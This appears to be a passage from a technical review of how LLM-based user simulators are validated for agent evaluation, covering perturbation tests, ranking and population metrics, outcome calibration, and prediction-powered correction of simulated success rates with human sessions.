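Some metrics were higher for the damaged simulator than for the original. When the damaged simulator approved broken work, SimulatorArena's interaction rating rose by one point out of ten, and VISTA's judge rated the simulated user as more consistent with its profile. The consistency result makes sense because "looks good, now do the next part" fits almost any profile. A team using VISTA's metrics to choose between the two simulators would almost always have picked the one that accepted broken work.

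The new suite has a similar problem with early stopping. The undamaged simulator writes more messages than real users do, so cutting its sessions short makes the overall statistics look more human. This raised the score for the mix of user actions by 18 points out of 100. The suite detected the fault only because it also compares each replay with the user it represents.

### Ranking, population and individual

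The new suite has three levels. The first compares rankings of agents. It scores each agent with the count of user reactions described earlier, in which accepting and stopping add a point and correcting and rejecting subtract one. Here is an invented example with 100 reactions and stops per agent:

| Agent | Accept or stop | Correct or reject | Extend or redirect | Score with simulated users | Score with real users |
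|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| B | 45 | 25 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| D | 35 | 45 | 20 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

Simulated users put A first and real users put B first. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so Kendall's rank correlation $K$ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The suite also checks the gaps between agents. It rescales each column of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, takes the average absolute difference $d$ between the columns, and computes

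$$L_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left[100\max(0, K) + 100\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{2/\sqrt{\pi}}\right)\right].$$

The constant $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, about 1.13, is the average difference between two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores. In the example, $d$ is about 0.32, so the order scores 67, the gaps score 72 and the total is 69. Because of the rescaling, a simulated user who overrates every agent by the same amount loses no points. A high score at this level therefore supports using the simulated user to rank agents, but not to estimate their success rates.

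The population level averages four comparisons between all simulated and all real users. One covers the mix of actions, such as reporting a bug, refining the result or adding a task:

$$\text{action score} = 100\sum_a \min(r_a, q_a),$$

where $r_a$ is the share of real users' messages with action $a$ and $q_a$ is the share for simulated users. If real users report bugs in 30% of their messages and simulated users in 50%, and everything else is one other action, the overlap is 30 + 50 = 80. The second comparison covers message length, session length, vocabulary, questions and code, and the third covers how much of the task information comes from the user.

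The last one checks whether users react to errors. It measures how much more often users respond negatively after an execution error than after a turn without one, and compares this figure for simulated and real users. Equal figures score 100, and each percentage point of difference lowers the score by half a point. This is too lenient, because if real users respond negatively 30 percentage points more often after an error, a simulated user who ignores errors still scores 85.

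At the individual level, a language model compares each replay with the original session. It checks whether the simulated user kept the same goal, whether each hard requirement was preserved in the conversation or the finished work, and whether the simulated user's style and standards of judgment match the real user's. The score for standards is the number of the real user's criteria that the simulated user applied, divided by the number it either applied or violated.

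One replay shows how difficult these judgments are. The real user wanted a YouTube channel and built it around alternate history, an idea the agent had suggested. With a new agent, the simulated user chose internet mysteries instead. VISTA's goal metric and SWE-Together's recall both gave full marks, while the new suite reported a major change of goal. Hengguang Zhou and colleagues count this as a success for their suite. But the real user had not asked for alternate history before the old agent suggested it, and a different agent can reasonably lead the same user to a different topic. The new suite may therefore penalise some of the adaptation a replay needs.

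The extracted profiles can also mistake an agent's choices for the user's requirements. One real user asked for speech models that run on an ordinary processor, and the agent picked two. The profile listed those two models as requirements, so a new agent that made a better choice would seem to have violated them.

### Six simulators on 351 sessions

Hengguang Zhou and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions with 348 users in 23 languages. The reference ranking of nine agents came from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

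| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores at the three levels, and no simulator leads on all of them. SimulatorArena's simulator ranks agents most accurately but is less faithful to individuals than the three profile-based ones. MIMESIS-9B resembles the population of real users about as well as most of the others but ranks agents least accurately. The ranking column matters most to a team choosing an agent, and the overall score partly hides those differences.

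The gaps in that column are uncertain, though. SimulatorArena's simulator has a rank correlation of 0.67 with the reference and the Sonnet 5 simulator has 0.44, which means they order 30 and 26 of the 36 pairs of agents the same way real users do. A simulator that ranked the nine agents at random would reach 0.44 about 6% of the time. The simulators also had different information. The profile-based ones received a detailed description of each user and could read the files, while MIMESIS-9B received only a goal and the agent's messages. This difference probably explains part of MIMESIS-9B's low individual score.

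### Limits of the perturbation study

The ten-out-of-ten result doesn't compare the suites fairly, because the same researchers chose the faults and built the suite that catches them. Some metrics match a fault almost directly. For example, the suite checks whether the simulated user kept the constraints, and one fault deletes them. A fairer test would use faults chosen by someone who hadn't seen the suite. The faults were also severe and usually affected every session, whereas a real simulator might approve broken work only occasionally.

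All levels depend heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the user profiles and labelled the reactions of both simulated and real users. If it tends to label complaints about one agent as approval, both rankings will contain the same mistake and agree more than they should. Comparing its labels with those from people, or from another company's model, on a sample of both kinds of session would show how serious this is.

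The suite is also poor at judging single sessions. For the five faults aimed at individual fidelity, its best metric separated damaged from undamaged replays with an AUROC of only 0.62. A threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the damaged replays would keep 10% of the undamaged ones, compared with 5% for random scores. The same metric separated real sessions from damaged replays much better (AUROC 0.90). But most of that separation must come from general differences between real and simulated users, since the metric barely distinguishes damaged replays from undamaged ones.

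Human raters also found the task hard. When they saw a damaged and an undamaged replay side by side, they picked out the damaged one 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. They did no better than chance when the damage was front-loading. So a developer who reads a few transcripts and finds nothing wrong has learned very little about whether the simulator is flawed.

The combined individual score was lower for the changed goal in 70% of single pairs, but when averaged over 100 sessions, it was lower in every draw. The suite is therefore better suited to comparing two simulators over a hundred sessions than to discarding bad sessions one by one.

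Any team can use the method without the suite by making its simulator approve everything or favour one agent, then checking whether its quality score falls. If the score doesn't fall, the team shouldn't rely on it to rule out that fault.

### How much of the agent a simulator tests

A faithful simulated user could still be a poor tester, for instance if it never asks for a refund. Lu and colleagues therefore include three measures of *coverage* in VISTA. One asks how evenly the agent uses its tools, and another how much its tool calls differ between sessions with the same goal. The third, transition entropy, measures how predictable the next tool call is:

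$$\text{TE} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\frac{H_i}{\log_2 N}, \qquad H_i = \sum_j P(j \mid i)\,\log_2\frac{1}{P(j \mid i)},$$

where $P(j \mid i)$ is how often the agent's next call after tool $i$ goes to tool $j$, $N$ is the number of tools, and $R$ is the set of tools that another call ever follows. For an agent with 13 tools, like VISTA's shopping agent, a tool with only one possible successor contributes 0 and a tool with two equally likely successors contributes 0.27.

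VISTA also measures the cost of the simulation, the number of distinct agent faults it exposes, and how well the user's messages match the assigned profile, goal and knowledge. In the shopping test with GPT-5.4 as the user, a simulator that could both use the website and call tools exposed 79 faults, compared with 69 using only the website and 64 using only tools. Lu and colleagues suggest that coverage could be a cheap substitute for counting faults. In all their tests, the simulator that exposed the most faults had the highest or joint highest coverage, but the differences were tiny. In the shopping test, its transition entropy was 0.34, compared with 0.33 for the other two.

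Coverage also depends on the agent, since an agent that called tools at random would produce high entropy with any user. Coverage is therefore useful for comparing simulators only when they all talk to the same agent. The consistency scores barely distinguish simulators, with goal consistency ranging from 95.5% to 100% across every simulator, model and setting. Human raters gave the same kinds of simulated user only about 2 out of 3 for sounding human.

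### The right success rate for the wrong reasons

Another way to test a simulator is to check whether agents succeed and fail with it as they do with people. *CUEing User Simulators* calls this *outcome calibration* and separates it from how closely a simulator resembles human users. It uses 483 human sessions from the 451-person study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time, and has different simulators attempt the same tasks with the same GPT-5.2 agent. A language model also helped decide whether the user, the agent or the environment had caused each failure.

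These are the results with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite playing the user and, where the method allows it, a persona based on the person who had done the task:

| Simulator | Naturalness (0–1) | Error in the success rate | Error in the share of failures caused by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | – | 21 points | 12 points |
| Evolved personas | 0.89 | 34 points | 67 points |
| RealUserSim | 0.28 | 32 points | 62 points |
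| CUE | 0.57 | 12 points | 6 points |

The evolved personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* scored highest on naturalness, partly because the search that produced them optimised the same features that the score uses. They also had the largest errors in both outcome columns. The simulator without a persona had smaller outcome errors than two of the three simulators with one. CUE had the smallest errors here, but when GPT-5.4 Mini simulated the user, CUE's error in the success rate was 9 points, the same as without a persona.

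A simulator can also produce an accurate success rate but get the causes of failure wrong. When RealUserSim ran on GPT-5.4 Mini with personas that weren't matched to the original participants, its success rate was 5 points off, but the share of failures caused by the user was 38 points off. A developer who trusted the success rate and then studied the failed sessions would draw the wrong conclusions about what to fix.

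CUE builds its matched personas from the complete human session, so information about the outcome could leak into them. Its training reduces this risk but can't eliminate it. Leakage probably isn't the main reason for CUE's good results, though, because personas generated without the matching session had the same 12-point error with Gemini. Every session used the same agent, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Nobody has shown that better outcome calibration leads to a better ranking of agents.

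### Treating the simulator as a measuring instrument

At Meta, Luo and Gao require a simulator to pass checks before they use it to judge an agent. Their main rule for replays is that the simulated user must express every aim of the original customer and add none. Tone and wording matter less, because a fluent simulator that changes the task unnoticed can make an agent look better or worse than it is.

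They set four criteria:

- The simulated user keeps the original aims.
- Its behaviour fits the customer or the assigned persona.
- Its messages are understandable and don't reveal its instructions.
- Repeated runs with an unchanged agent give much the same results.

Luo and Gao ask people whether a simulated conversation seems more natural than an exact replay, but they don't accept a favourable answer as proof that the task is intact. The perturbation study supports this caution. Luo and Gao don't publish results for their own simulator on these criteria, so their contribution here is the procedure.

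The stability check is easy for any team to copy, but it needs many sessions. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and a team tests it in two runs of 200 independent sessions, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 9 percentage points between the runs. Using the same tasks in both runs narrows this range. Teams should repeat the check whenever the model behind the simulator changes.

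### Correcting the simulated score with human sessions

A team can also measure the simulator's error on a small sample and subtract it. Suppose an agent succeeds in 74% of 2,000 simulated sessions, each on a different task. The team picks 100 of these tasks at random and has people play the user with the same agent. On these 100 tasks, the agent succeeds in 72% of the simulated sessions and 62% of the human ones. The simulator overstates the success rate by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 74 − 10 = 64%.

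In general, with $H_i$ and $S_i$ as the human and simulated results on shared task $i$,

$$\hat\theta = \bar S + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i - S_i), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma_S^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{H-S}^2}{n}.$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average of the $N$ simulated results, $n$ is the number of shared tasks, and the $\sigma^2$ terms are variances. The variance formula is exact only when $\bar S$ leaves out the shared tasks, but including them makes little difference when they are 100 of 2,000. More simulated sessions shrink only the first term. The second depends on the number of human sessions and on how closely the simulated and human results match on each task.

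This is an example of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for combining a few measurements with many machine predictions. Its confidence intervals are valid however bad the predictions are, and better predictions make them narrower. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the simulated results:

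$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \lambda\bar S + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i - \lambda S_i).$$

A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 leaves the simulator out. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human sessions alone.

The weight matters a great deal for user simulators. These are the standard errors in the example, in percentage points, for different correlations between the human and simulated results on the same task:

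| Correlation | Human sessions only | Full correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

If the correlation is below about 0.5, the full correction is less precise than ignoring the simulator and reporting 62%. Current simulators may well be in that range. *CUEing User Simulators* reports a best macro F1 of 0.62 for predicting individual human outcomes, where random guessing gives about 0.5. If people and simulators succeed equally often, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. The best weight would then be about 0.26 and the estimate 62.5%, with a margin of error of 9 points. The 2,000 simulated sessions would add about as much precision as six more human sessions.

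Running the simulator several times on each task and averaging the results should raise the correlation, because a single pass or fail is a noisy measure of how hard a task is. The improvement is limited because people also vary.

None of the simulator studies above corrects its success rates this way, although the 451-person study has the paired sessions that the method needs. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the first author of *Prediction-Powered Inference*, also co-wrote the perturbation study, so the two lines of work may soon be combined.

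### Choosing the human sessions

The correction works only if the shared tasks are a random sample of all the tasks. A team that picks the tasks on which its agent did badly will measure the wrong gap. The people must also resemble the agent's real users, because their results are the standard for correcting the simulator's. If they forget half of their instructions, the corrected results will reflect their mistakes. The agent and the simulator must stay the same throughout, and nobody should have used these human sessions to improve the simulator.

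Sampling separately from each type of task, or *stratifying*, ensures that the rare types are included. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues recommend covering every domain and both easier and harder tasks. The results then need weights. Suppose that 80% of the tasks in the example are retail and 20% are airline, but the human sample contains 50 of each:

| Domain | Simulated | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
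| Retail | 75% | 71% | 4 points |
| Airline | 69% | 53% | 16 points |

The unweighted average of the gaps is 10 points, as before. Weighting the gaps by the real mix of tasks gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4 points, so the corrected estimate is about 68% instead of 64%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites a stratified version of the method that Fisch and colleagues developed in 2024 to evaluate language models.

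A correction for one agent shouldn't be applied to another. If the simulator favours agent A, subtracting the same 10 points from every agent's score leaves A in front. To check a ranking, people have to use several of the agents on the same tasks. At the $11 per session that Dou and colleagues paid, 100 sessions with each of five agents would cost $5,500. With that many sessions, two agents with success rates near 60% have to be about 13 points apart before the difference is clear, or somewhat less if they are compared task by task. So a study of this size can confirm that one agent is much better than another, but it can't rank close competitors.

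### What a report should state

Xuhui Zhou and colleagues advise benchmark builders to report the simulator's behaviour, the agent's success and the users' ratings separately, because a simulator can match people on one and not on the others. In their view, it is enough for people to repeat some of the tasks after a broad comparison with simulated users, if the builders report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same. Agreement between several simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model or prompt, but simulators can share a bias, so the human comparison is still necessary.

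Together with the other findings in this section, this suggests that a report should include:

- *The simulator.* The exact model version and settings, the full prompt, what the simulated user can see and do, and the rules for ending a session.
- *The grading.* Who or what graded the sessions, what evidence the grader had, and whether the same model also played the user or the agent.
- *The sessions.* The number of tasks and runs per task, the uncertainty of each result, and how many sessions the team discarded for each agent and why.
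- *The simulator's faults.* How often it broke its instructions in a sample that people checked, and how many of the agent's failures it caused.
- *The human comparison.* Who the participants were, how the team chose their tasks, and the human and simulated results side by side for each type of task.
- *Earlier use.* Whether the agent was trained or tuned with this simulator, and whether the human sessions had already been used to improve it.

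For the example above, the main result would take three sentences: "The agent succeeded in 74% of 2,000 sessions with simulated users. On 100 randomly chosen tasks, it succeeded in 72% of sessions with simulated users and 62% with people. We estimate that it would succeed with people on about 63% of all tasks, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points."
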